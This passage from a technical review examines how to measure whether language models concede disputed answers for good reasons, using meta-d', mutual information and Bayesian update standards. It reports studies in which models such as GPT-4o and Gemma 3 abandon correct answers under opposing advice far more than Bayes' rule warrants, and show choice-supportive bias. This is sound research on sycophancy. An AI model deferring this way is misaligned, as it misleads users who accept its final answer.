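Step 2 holds c' fixed rather than c because the same c can be moderate for one observer and extreme for another. Maniscalco and Lau illustrate this with an observer who has a d' of 3 and a c of 1. The upper curve is centred at 1.5, so the threshold, at 1, lies below its centre. If d' fell to 1 and c stayed at 1, the threshold would lie well above the upper curve's new centre of 0.5. Holding c' at one third instead moves the threshold to 0.33, which keeps it in the same relative position between the two centres.

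Step 4 treats A and B answers separately because respondents may be readier to doubt one of them. Suppose an observer with a d' of 2 and no lean toward either option concedes within a distance of 1 on both sides. It gives up 86 percent of its wrong answers and 41 percent of its right ones. If it instead concedes within 1.5 after answering A and within 0.76 after answering B, it still gives up 86 percent of its wrong answers, but now 46 percent of its right ones. A type-2 ROC drawn from both answers together would fall, suggesting poorer self-knowledge, although the evidence is the same. Fitting one m to the two separate curves avoids this. Maniscalco and Lau's method treats poor coordination between the two sides as a matter of bias, though they acknowledge that one could instead count it as a real failure of self-knowledge.

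To show what a fall in meta-d' looks like, they simulated ten million trials by an observer with a type-1 d' of 2, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the evidence before each confidence rating. This noise did not affect the answers, but it lowered meta-d' to 1.07, giving an M-ratio of just over one half. The observer's confidence ratings distinguished correct from incorrect answers only as well as those of an ideal observer with about half the d'.

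### What the ratio means

An M-ratio of 0.7 means that 30 percent of the evidence available for the decision, in units of d', is missing from the confidence judgment. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a ratio above 1 means that confidence reflects information beyond what produced the answer. Barrett and colleagues simulated such a case by letting evidence accumulate after the answer, and meta-d' exceeded d', as it should. When they instead let the evidence decay before the confidence rating, meta-d' stayed nearly constant as they moved the thresholds.

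Meta-d' and the M-ratio measure different things. Maniscalco and Lau compare two observers with a meta-d' of 1, one with a type-1 d' of 1 and the other with a d' of 2. Their ratings separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, but only the first uses all its evidence when rating. Meta-d' matters more to a user who must decide when to trust a model. The M-ratio is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model could judge itself better without knowing more about the subject.

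Neither number identifies the mechanism behind it. An M-ratio of one half could come from noise in the evidence behind confidence or, as Fleming and Lau note, from confidence thresholds that vary from trial to trial. A model that often concedes at random and one that only weakly detects its errors could therefore receive the same score.

### Different answers and unequal variance

A model's confidence may track its accuracy better for one answer than for the other. When a model is asked whether a piece of code contains a bug, its confidence might be lower when it reports a bug that isn't there, but hardly lower when it misses a real one. To measure such differences, Maniscalco and Lau define a response-specific meta-d', which is fitted separately to each of the two possible answers, A and B. In one simulation, they made confidence noisier after A than after B. The overall fit gave a single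 meta-d' of 1.17, which hid the difference, while the separate fits gave 0.77 for A and 1.56 for B.

This refinement conflicts with another possible explanation of the same data. The method assumes that the two type-1 curves are equally wide. Researchers test this by collecting several pairs of type-1 hit and false-alarm rates, converting them with z, and drawing a line, called the z-ROC, through the results. Moving the threshold by one unit changes each z value by one divided by the width of its curve. The slope of the line is therefore the width of the A curve divided by the width of the B curve, which is 1 if the widths are equal and below 1 if the B curve is wider.

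Psychologists often take the extra pairs of rates from confidence ratings. They might count only highly confident B answers as B answers, as if the respondent had been more cautious. But those pairs then depend on how well the respondent judges itself. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer with unequal widths and a true slope of 0.7. A model with equal widths, and separate meta-d' values of 1.05 and 2.40 for the two answers, reproduced the data with a slope of 0.72. They then simulated an observer with equal widths whose confidence was noisy only after A answers, and a model with unequal widths fitted those data with a slope of 0.75. Confidence ratings alone were therefore not enough to distinguish the two explanations reliably.

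On the page that distributes the software, *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, Maniscalco therefore recommends assuming equal widths unless a researcher can measure the type-1 ROC without confidence ratings. Measuring it that way requires changing how often B is true, or the penalty for each kind of error, and observing how the answers change. This experiment is easy to run on a language model, because a researcher can ask it the same questions under many different instructions. It works only if the instructions don't change the model's type-1 sensitivity.

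A researcher with graded concessions can also use the slope to check direct scoring before relying on z(H) − z(F). If the two curves for concessions were normal and equally wide, as direct scoring assumes, plotting z(H) against z(F) at every level of the scale would give a straight line with a slope of 1. For the ideal observer with a d' of 1, the average slope is about 1.1, which is why its type-2 d' rises as it concedes more.

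### Three models on three binary tasks

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) fitted meta-d' to three models from 2025: GPT-5 with medium reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp without reasoning, and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each model judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. The model gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in response to a single prompt, and each sentence had its own conversation. The sentiment task used 20,000 sentences, and the other two used 10,000 each. The sentiment task needed more because d' was above 3 on it, so errors were rare.

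| Task and model | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment: GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment: DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment: Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing: GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing: DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing: Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
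| Missing "the": GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the": DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the": Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every M-ratio was reliably below 1, so all three models lost some of their evidence when rating confidence, but they kept most of it. This weakens one argument for direct scoring, that models' stated confidence is nearly uninformative. On simple two-option tasks with enough trials, stated confidence contained plenty of information even where it varied little.

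The comparisons within one model are the strongest evidence for correcting AUROC2. DeepSeek's AUROC2 fell from 0.80 on sentiment to 0.57 on missing words, which on its own suggests that the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on the missing words. But DeepSeek used a similar share of its evidence on both tasks, with an M-ratio of about 0.7, and had much less evidence on the harder one. GPT-5 showed the same pattern, with M-ratios between 0.83 and 0.87 and AUROC2 values between 0.73 and 0.87. Across all nine cases, AUROC2 closely tracked d', with a rank correlation of 0.9.

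AUROC2 and the M-ratio ranked two models in opposite orders in one comparison. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC2 on the sentiment task than Mistral had on the speech-or-writing task (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Both differences were statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean chose this pair to illustrate the problem, and the two cases differ in task as well as model. When they compared models on the same task, the two measures led to much the same conclusions. AUROC2 may therefore often be adequate for ranking models on a common set of questions, particularly if the models have similar accuracy.

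Type-1 ability does not fully explain the reversal either. On a continuous scale, an ideal observer with DeepSeek's meta-d' of 2.25 would have an AUROC2 of about 0.83, and one with Mistral's 1.77 would have about 0.77. That difference is less than half the observed gap. Much of the rest probably arose because the models used the full confidence scale only on the sentiment task, while Mistral mostly used two levels elsewhere. With so few levels, the type-2 ROC has few points, and the area under the straight lines between them is too small. Fitting meta-d' largely avoids this problem because it estimates where the boundaries between levels lie.

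The study compared only confidence ratings and answers, and no user disputed the model's answers. A model could rate its confidence well when asked and still abandon the answers it was most confident in as soon as a user objected.

### What a challenge study would need

To fit meta-d' to concessions, a researcher would start with questions that have two options, each correct about half the time. The type-1 d' needs two alternatives. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) withdrew M-ratios that an earlier version had estimated from open-ended questions, because forcing such questions into the formulas had kept the ratio near 1. Having only two options also prevents the model from switching to a third answer, which was a problem in earlier challenge experiments.

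The questions should include those that the model answers differently from one attempt to the next. Basta and colleagues removed these so that chance changes of answer would not look like concessions. In the theory behind meta-d', however, these answers are the ones nearest the threshold, and a model with high metacognitive sensitivity would concede them first. Removing them would leave gaps in the middle of both curves that the fitted model does not have. A control conversation without a challenge can measure chance changes instead.

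The researcher would then dispute every answer in the same words and record the response on a scale from firm hold to full concession. The model could choose the level itself from, say, four statements ranging from "I am keeping my answer" to "I was wrong". This is easy to score, but it is close to asking for stated confidence, which may not match what the model does. Alternatively, the researcher could measure behavior by repeating the challenge for several turns and recording when the model gives way. A concession on the first turn would count as full, and no concession by the last turn would count as a firm hold. But models mostly concede early, as Basta and colleagues found, so the later turns might add few usable levels.

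The number of levels also needs testing, because Servajean and Servajean note that changing a confidence scale can change the measured efficiency. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) applies meta-d' across several scale designs to study that effect. In principle, a choice between holding and conceding would be enough. Fleming and Lau explain that the ideal observer's curves for different values of d' never overlap, so a single point identifies the curve. But one point cannot show whether the respondent follows that curve elsewhere, which is the main reason to collect more points.

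With four confidence levels, two possible answers and two possible truths, the data consist of 16 counts. Maniscalco's software requires only these counts and the assumed ratio of widths. Barrett and colleagues advise against using meta-d' when the counts are so lopsided that the rates entering the fit fall below 5 percent or rise above 95 percent. Llama 3.3 70B would have fallen outside these limits in every condition of the earlier study.

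A researcher could run the procedure once with a neutral request to recheck and once with a user who insists on the other option. If insistence only made the model more willing to concede, meta-d' would stay the same while the confidence thresholds moved. If meta-d' fell, the model's concessions would track its errors less closely. A meta-d' above the type-1 d' would suggest that the challenge prompted the model to find evidence it hadn't used at first.

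A high M-ratio would not mean that the concessions improved the model's accuracy. With two equally likely options, an ideal observer always picks the one its evidence favors, so even its least confident answer is at least as likely to be right as wrong. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a rule for when pushback helps. Applied to two-option questions, the rule is that accuracy rises only if it was below H / (H + F) beforehand. For the ideal observer with d' and k both at 1, that threshold is 59 percent and its accuracy is 69 percent. Full reversals at that k would lower its accuracy to 55 percent, even with an M-ratio of 1. Conceding would improve its accuracy only if it had further evidence, from rechecking or from the user.

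No published study appears to have fitted meta-d' to graded concessions. *Room to Reconsider* comes close, since it recorded the probability a model assigned to its chosen option before the challenge and whether the model then abandoned that option. But the concessions were all-or-nothing, and the study did not fit meta-d'. Its results suggest that concessions would yield a different score from confidence ratings, because uncertainty about the answer cannot explain all of the concessions. When challenged, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3 percent of the correct answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90 percent, and OLMo-2 7B abandoned 12.8 percent.

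## The case for measures without a model of the evidence

Meta-d' is defined for a choice between two alternatives, but the answers that users dispute are often free text, such as an explanation, a name or a piece of code. Some researchers therefore use measures that need only two facts about each answer: whether it was right, and either how confident the model was or whether it conceded. These measures make no assumption about how the evidence behind the confidence is distributed.

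### Why open-ended questions have no type-1 d'

TriviaQA, a widely used set of trivia questions, includes a question about which English county Henry I was born in. A model that answers Kent instead of the accepted answer, Yorkshire, is wrong, but its error is neither a type-1 miss nor a type-1 false alarm. Those terms apply only when every question offers two options, A and B. A question with dozens of possible answers therefore has no type-1 d', which is needed to fit meta-d'.

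Multiple-choice questions with more than two options raise a similar problem. Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* and noted that most apply only to two-choice tasks.

### A ratio fixed near 1

Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, applied meta-d' to open-ended questions in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* and later withdrew the results. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (two versions of Llama 3, one of Mistral and one of Gemma 2) answered 5,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven levels of randomness, for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli measured a model's confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer.

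The first version of the paper reported M-ratios. Because the questions had no A and B, the calculation in effect used "right" and "wrong" instead and treated the confidence level as the model's response. The type-1 d' measured how far apart right and wrong answers were at the middle of the confidence scale, and meta-d' measured the same separation at the other levels. Both numbers came from the same table of correctness against confidence.

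If confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width, the separation is the same at every level, so the ratio is exactly 1. This holds whether the curves nearly coincide or hardly overlap. The ratio can differ from 1 only if the curves depart from that shape, for instance by having unequal widths. Cacioli confirmed this in a version dated July 15, 2026, which withdrew the M-ratios. Those ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the slopes of the z-ROC, which measure how unequal the widths are.

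### Information about correctness

*Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) proposes the replacement, which measures how much a model's confidence reduces an observer's uncertainty about whether the answer was right. A concession can take the place of the confidence rating, since it is also a response that may or may not coincide with the model's errors.

Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits. If a share p of some group of answers is wrong, the entropy of correctness in that group is

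h(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 bit when half the answers are wrong, and 0 when all or none of them are. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, a user disputes every answer, and the model responds as follows:

| | Model holds | Model concedes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer was right** | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| **Answer was wrong** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Total** | 62 | 38 | 100 |

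1. Before seeing the model's response, an observer knows only that 20 percent of the answers are wrong. The entropy is h(0.20), or 0.722 bits.
2. Of the 62 answers the model held, 6 were wrong, or 9.7 percent. The entropy among them is 0.459 bits.
3. Of the 38 answers it conceded, 14 were wrong, or 36.8 percent. The entropy among them is 0.949 bits.
4. The average remaining entropy, weighted by the size of each group, is 0.62 × 0.459 + 0.38 × 0.949, or 0.645 bits.
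5. The response therefore removed 0.722 − 0.645 = 0.077 bits. This is the mutual information between correctness and concession.
6. Dividing by the entropy at the start gives 0.077 / 0.722, or 0.106.

The result is the normalised metacognitive information. Knowing whether this model held or conceded an answer removed about 11 percent of the uncertainty about whether the answer was right. The value would be 1 if the model conceded all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, and 0 if it conceded both at the same rate. In a small sample, even random concessions appear to carry some information. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidence levels among the answers 2,000 times and subtracting the average information that remains.

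The calculation works for any number of confidence levels, and extra levels raise the score if the model uses them well. An ideal observer with a type-1 d' of 1 scores about 0.04 if it can only hold or concede, with the cutoff at a distance of 1 from its threshold, and about 0.05 if it chooses among four graded responses. Dayan considers this an advantage over meta-d', because someone who can distinguish an 82 percent chance of being right from an 88 percent chance tells the listener more.

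Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, adopted nearly the same measure for the same reason. Their models gave one answer and one confidence score, and the possible answers to an open-ended question are not fixed in advance. They point out that the measure is undefined when a model's answers are all right or all wrong, because there is then no uncertainty about whether its answers are correct.

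### Accuracy, information and abstention

In the July 15 version, Cacioli found that the four models' normalised information on TriviaQA ranged from 0.143 to 0.328, and that their ranking by information was the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. Gemma 2, the most accurate at 60.0 percent, had the lowest value, and Mistral, the least accurate at 42.7 percent, had the highest. Cacioli suggested that a better model's remaining errors might be near-misses, which are harder for any confidence signal to detect, and declined to conclude that accurate models monitor themselves badly.

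Marking errors may also contribute to this pattern. The scoring program compared each reply with a list of accepted answers and allowed only small spelling differences, so it may have marked some right answers as wrong.

The study had many of the usual safeguards. Cacioli registered the hypotheses for three of the models in advance, tested each estimate against shuffled data, computed confidence intervals and repeated the analysis on Natural Questions. None of this would expose such an error, because every check used the same scoring program. Marking right answers wrong lowers a model's apparent accuracy. It can also inflate the information measure if those answers are oddly worded and the model gave them low probability, because confidence then predicts the program's scores better than it predicts whether the answers are correct.

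The paper also relates the measure to abstention, in which a system answers only the questions it is most confident about. The gain from answering the most confident half is the accuracy on that half minus the accuracy on the full set. Mistral gained 28.0 percentage points and Gemma 2 gained 17.4, and across the four models the information measure had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the gain. The link is plausible but partly built in, because both quantities come from the same marks and confidence values.

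It also rests on only four models. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly and a 1 in 12 chance of being either identical or exactly reversed. The chance of a rank correlation of at least 0.8 is 1 in 6. The perfect inverse correlation with accuracy is weak evidence for the same reason, as Cacioli acknowledges. The differences between individual models are better supported, since each estimate draws on thousands of answers.

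### M-ratios and numerical precision

Work on quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, has also reported M-ratios from open-ended questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the same 3,000 questions in a compressed format of about five bits per weight and in a 16-bit format. The M-ratios for four subject areas were uncorrelated across the two formats. Arts and literature rose from 0.606, the lowest of the four, to 1.542, the highest, while geography fell from 1.210 to 0.798. Taken at face value, these figures mean that compression changes the subjects in which a model's confidence best tracks its errors.

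AUROC2 ranked the four areas identically in both formats. The instability therefore came from converting a type-2 ROC into an M-ratio, a step Cacioli found to be invalid for such questions. Cacioli's July 15 results support this explanation. For the same model in the same compressed format, they rank arts and literature first among the four areas, whereas the M-ratio had ranked it last. The abstract of the quantisation work still presents the M-ratios as the main finding, but it recommends AUROC2 as the safer measure for systems that rely on such a profile.

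### The reply from defenders of meta-d'

Cacioli's argument applies to open-ended questions and does not count against meta-d' in tasks with two alternatives. Rahnev provides the most thorough defence of meta-d' for those tasks. Using six large datasets from human perception experiments, he tested how much each of the 17 measures changed with task difficulty, bias toward one answer and general confidence. AUROC2 depended strongly on difficulty, the M-ratio only weakly, and no measure clearly outperformed the M-ratio overall. The comparison did not include Dayan's measure.

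Rahnev's defence also has limits. The M-ratio becomes unstable when d' is close to zero, so he recommends tasks with a d' above 1 (roughly 69 percent accuracy). He also advises against treating every M-ratio below 1 as a sign that evidence was lost between the answer and the confidence rating.

The information measure controls for difficulty less well than the M-ratio does. Dividing by the entropy of correctness adjusts for how many answers are wrong, but not for how detectable the errors are. An ideal observer scores about 0.06 with a type-1 d' of 1 and about 0.19 with a d' of 2, although its M-ratio is 1 in both cases. Like AUROC2, the measure therefore favors the more knowledgeable of two models that judge their own answers equally well.

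Dayan's second normalisation avoids this by dividing the information by the amount an ideal observer with the same type-1 d' would provide. In his data, it agrees closely with the M-ratio. But it needs a type-1 d', so it can't be used for the open-ended questions that motivated the change of measure. Steyvers and colleagues describe another correction, the relative metainformation of Meyen and colleagues, which uses the least and the most information possible at a given accuracy. When there are more than two possible answers, this correction requires either the model's probabilities for all of them or enough data to estimate how often each is true.

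A defender of meta-d' could instead make the task binary. The researcher would show the model a question with a proposed answer, correct half the time, and ask whether the answer is true. This gives a proper d', and a user can dispute the model's verdict as easily as any other. But judging a proposed answer is a different task from producing one. A model might recognise Yorkshire as the right answer when shown it, yet write Kent when it has to name the county itself.

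If the task must stay open-ended, the remaining option is to compare conditions within one model while its accuracy stays fixed. Steyvers and colleagues did this when they trained GPT-4.1 mini to state its confidence better. They sampled ten answers to each question, measured how often the answers agreed, and trained the model to report the accuracy typical of that level of agreement. Across three sets of questions, AUROC2 rose by 0.17 while accuracy changed by only 0.01, so easier questions or better answers cannot explain the gain. The information measure showed the same pattern. *Rescaling confidence* made a similar comparison using meta-d' itself and found that a 0–20 scale consistently gave higher efficiency than the usual 0–100 scale.

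The information measure has an advantage even on binary tasks when a model rechecks its work after a challenge, because the model may find evidence it didn't use in its first answer. Dayan simulated a judge who receives a noisy copy of the evidence behind an answer and some independent evidence, with a type-1 d' of 1. The M-ratio was 1.7 and the normalised information 0.12 when the independent evidence was poor, and they rose to 4.5 and 0.7 when it was good. An M-ratio of 4.5 is hard to interpret because it divides by a d' that no longer limits what the judge can know. The normalised information has a fixed maximum of 1, so 0.7 means the judge removed 70 percent of the uncertainty.

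### What the information measure loses

The main drawback of mutual information for concessions is that it doesn't measure direction. It depends only on how well one variable predicts the other, so swapping the labels "hold" and "concede" leaves it unchanged. Dayan acknowledges that a subject who said "high confidence" whenever an error was likely would likewise score as well as one who used the words normally. The table compares four patterns of concession.

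| Pattern | H | F | Right at first | d' | c | AUROC2 | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 70% | 30% | 50% | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.119 |
| Selective, easier questions | 70% | 30% | 80% | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.106 |
| Selective but readier to concede | 90% | 59% | 50% | 1.05 | −0.75 | 0.66 | 0.096 |
| Reversed | 30% | 70% | 50% | −1.05 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.119 |

The reversed model gives up most of its right answers and keeps most of its wrong ones, yet it scores the same as the selective model. An observer who knew about the reversal could exploit it by trusting the answers the model abandons, but a user who accepts the model's final answer would be misled. Reversals can occur in challenge studies, as when Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones in Huang and Zhang's counter task. A reversal shows up as an AUROC2 below 0.5.

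The measure also gives no separate estimate of bias, and with only two possible responses it varies with bias. The model in the third row has the same d' as the selective model but a lower score, because it concedes so often. Its AUROC2 is also lower, since a single pair of rates gives only one point on the type-2 ROC. Grading the concessions would reduce this effect for both measures. A researcher who wants an index of bias without assuming normal curves can average H and F, which gives the rate at which the model would concede if half its answers were wrong.

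A challenge study on open-ended questions could avoid most of these difficulties by storing the model's first answers and replaying each one under different challenges, such as a neutral request to recheck and an insistent objection. Accuracy before the challenge and the mix of easy and hard errors would then be identical in every condition, so a fall in AUROC2 or in normalised information would have to come from how the model responded to the challenge. The researcher would still need graded responses, or an assumption about the shape of the curves, to tell whether the model had become less selective or only more likely to concede.

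## The case for comparing concessions with a Bayesian update

Direct scoring, meta-d' and the model-free measures all score a concession by whether the model's first answer was right, without accounting for how reliable the objecting user is. Yet a model should respond differently to a specialist who is nearly always right than to someone who is guessing, even if its own evidence is the same. A fixed threshold on fixed evidence cannot represent that difference. The Bayesian approach treats the objection as further evidence and compares how far the model's confidence moves with how far it should move.

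### How far an objection should move a model

Suppose a model answers a two-option question with confidence p, the probability it gives to its own answer. An adviser who gets a share r of such questions right then picks the other option. If the model was right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − r. If the model was wrong, the adviser is right, which happens with probability r. Bayes' rule gives the confidence the model should have left:

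p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

If the agent's confidence is 0.75 and an adviser who is 70 percent accurate disagrees, the probability that the first answer is right is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.175), or 0.5625. The answer is still more likely right than wrong, so an ideal agent keeps it, with less confidence. If the adviser is 80 percent accurate, the probability is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20), or about 0.43, and the agent concedes. When the two mistakes are equally bad, the agent should concede exactly when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. An adviser who is right half the time should not change the agent's confidence.

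The formula assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. Shared misconceptions would change the remaining confidence but not the switching point, because when the two disagree on a two-option question, exactly one is right, and it is more likely to be the one that was more likely to be right beforehand.

Agreement should raise confidence by less than disagreement lowers it. If a model's confidence is 0.75, agreement from the adviser with 70 percent accuracy should raise it by 0.125, to 0.875, and disagreement should lower it by 0.1875. A model that reacts more strongly to opposition than to support is therefore not necessarily making an error, and only a comparison with the Bayesian figure can show whether it is.

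### An experiment that removes the model's memory

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a given city and measured each model's confidence by the probabilities of the tokens "a" and "b". They rescaled these probabilities so that confidence matched accuracy on a separate set of questions.

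A second prompt then varied three things:

- **The model's first answer:** the transcript either showed it or replaced it with "xx".
- **The advice:** another language model supposedly agreed, disagreed or had its answer blanked out.
- **The adviser's accuracy:** the prompt gave a figure from 50 to 100 percent, in steps of ten.

These make 36 conditions, and each model answered all its questions in each one. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy freely.

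Researchers can't hide a person's first answer from them, because people remember what they chose and how sure they felt. These models keep only the text in the prompt from one call to the next, so researchers can record an answer and its confidence and then leave both out of the next prompt. The model then receives the advice with the same information about the question as before, but no record of its first answer.

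Gemma 3 12B, a Google model and the study's main subject, changed its answer in 32.5 percent of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was shown. All the changes in the shown condition followed opposing advice. Initial confidence predicted these changes well, and the model switched less often when it had been more confident.

When the answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, Gemma nearly always switched below a threshold confidence and mostly held its answer above it. The threshold, where it switched half the time, was 0.77 for an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50 percent, 0.92 for 60 percent and 0.96 for 70 percent. A Bayesian agent's thresholds would be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Gemma did respond to the stated accuracy, but it gave an adviser with 50 percent accuracy the weight that a Bayesian agent would give one with 77 percent accuracy.

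### Two errors that partly cancel

Kumaran and colleagues divided each change in confidence by the change Bayes' rule prescribes, using the trials with the answer hidden. They also averaged the model's final confidence minus the Bayesian value. A negative average means the model had too little confidence left in its first answer.

| Model | Switched when opposed: hidden | Shown | Change ÷ Bayesian change: opposed | Supported | Gap when opposed: hidden | Shown |
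|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | no data | no data | no data | no data |

Opposing advice moved the three measurable models' confidence about two and a half to three and a half times as far as a Bayesian update would, while supporting advice moved it by nearly the right amount. These ratios are undefined for an adviser with 50 percent accuracy, where the Bayesian change is zero, and can be very large when that change is small. The average gaps are more reliable and show the same pattern, though GPT-4o's confidence was already 0.15 below the ideal with the answer hidden and no advice, so advice explains only about half of its shortfall. o1-preview could not be measured because OpenAI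 did not supply its token probabilities. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, switched more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed, and the researchers did not analyze it further.

Showing the model its own answer had the opposite effect. With no advice, Gemma 3 12B never changed an answer it could see, and its confidence rose to 0.21 above the Bayesian value although it had learned nothing new. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, the tendency to think better of an option because one has chosen it. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* reports this bias in experiments across 19 models, with tasks adapted from studies of people.

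Two further experiments narrowed down the cause. In one, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the transcript sometimes showed the wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed 74.5 percent of those planted errors, so it was not just copying what it saw. In the other, the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different language model. The bias disappeared, with 33.2 percent of answers changed when shown and 31.3 percent when hidden. The prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have contributed, but the result suggests that the bias depends on the answer being the model's own.

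Users normally talk to a model that can see its earlier answer, so both errors occur together. In Gemma 3 27B they cancelled almost exactly, leaving an average gap of 0.01. A researcher who tested only ordinary conversations might have concluded that this model weighs objections well. In GPT-4o, the effect of opposing advice was much stronger than the other error, and the model followed the advice nearly as often as if it had never answered.

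### Later models and the weight of the model's own view

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tests part of this on two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). It takes questions that the models answered correctly and adds a source that endorses a wrong option. The models adopted the wrong option more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20 to 50 to 90 percent. These results confirm that 2026 models respond to stated reliability, but without measurements of confidence they don't show that the models respond too much.

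Shapira and colleagues also show why a model shouldn't be judged by its deference to users alone. In a comparison where half the suggestions were correct, Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent of those from users and 98 percent of those from sources such as an expert or a textbook. Opus 5 adopted 21 and 27 percent. Opus looks much better by the first measure, but it also dismissed most of the suggestions from sources it had reason to trust.

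An excessive update can come from giving the adviser too much weight or from giving one's own view too little. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, separate these using log odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. On this scale Bayes' rule is plain addition: the adviser's log odds are subtracted for opposition and added for support. Kawada and Kellis let the model's own log odds count with a weight w:

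final log odds = w × initial log odds + effect of the advice

A Bayesian agent has a w of 1. In nine open models doing arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. These models saw the proposed answer before giving one of their own, so the setting resembles the hidden condition.

Underweighting its own confidence can be enough to make a model concede without justification. A confidence of 0.75 is 1.10 in log odds, which a w of 0.4 reduces to 0.44. Disagreement from an adviser with 70 percent accuracy then subtracts 0.85, leaving −0.41, or a confidence of 0.40. The model concedes where an ideal agent would keep its answer, even though it has given the adviser the right weight, so teaching it to distrust advisers would address the wrong fault.

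### The same concession under two standards

Suppose a model gives up an answer in which it had a confidence of 0.75.

| Adviser's accuracy | First answer | Signal detection | Bayesian standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Wrong | Hit | Should have held |
| 70% | Right | False alarm | Should have held |
| 80% | Wrong | Hit | Should have conceded |
| 80% | Right | False alarm | Should have conceded |

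Shapira and colleagues argue for using a Bayesian standard to judge concessions by what the model had reason to believe, rather than using signal detection to judge them by the truth. They argue this because a model doesn't know the correct answer, and good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, while a baseless assertion is sometimes true.

The difference matters most when researchers interpret c, the measure of bias toward deference. If the ideal observer with a type-1 d' of 1 follows Bayes' rule, it gives up 71 percent of its wrong answers and 47 percent of its right ones against an adviser with 70 percent accuracy, for a c of −0.25. If the adviser is 80 percent accurate, the rates rise to 90 and 73 percent and c falls to −0.96. Direct scoring would show a much stronger bias toward deference in the second case, even though the observer deferred by exactly the right amount both times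 and would have been wrong to keep c constant.

Signal detection can accommodate this if researchers treat the best criterion as dependent on the adviser. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does so for people advised by an AI system. Readiness to accept the advice helped when the system was more accurate than the person, and it helped more the better the person was at telling correct advice from incorrect. This pattern reversed when the person was more accurate.

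Bayes' rule cannot replace d', however. A model could report a confidence of 0.75 in every answer and be right three times in four. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, and it could follow Bayes' rule exactly by conceding every answer to an adviser with 80 percent accuracy and none to an adviser with 70 percent. Its hit and false-alarm rates would then always be equal, so its concessions would not distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, even though it deferred by the right amount.

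### Confidence and reliability in practice

A researcher needs calibrated confidence to apply the standard. If a model reports 0.75 confidence but is right only 65 percent of the time, the formula favors keeping its answer when an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees, even though conceding would be better. For some models, researchers can get the confidence figure from token probabilities, which track correctness better than the stated confidence that Kumaran compared them with.

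The adviser's accuracy is harder to obtain because ordinary users do not state theirs and may claim expertise they lack. When users choose what to dispute, how much more often they object to wrong answers than to right ones is a better measure than overall accuracy. Someone who disputes 30 percent of a model's wrong answers and 5 percent of its right ones misses most errors, but each objection carries as much weight as opposition from an adviser with 86 percent accuracy.

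Even when an experiment states an adviser's accuracy, the stated figure can be wrong. If the adviser opposes every answer the model gives to two-option questions, it is right exactly as often as the model is wrong. On Gemma 3 12B's questions, that was about a quarter of the time, regardless of the accuracy stated in the prompt. A model that believed the prompt and followed Bayes' rule would have lost accuracy despite reasoning correctly.

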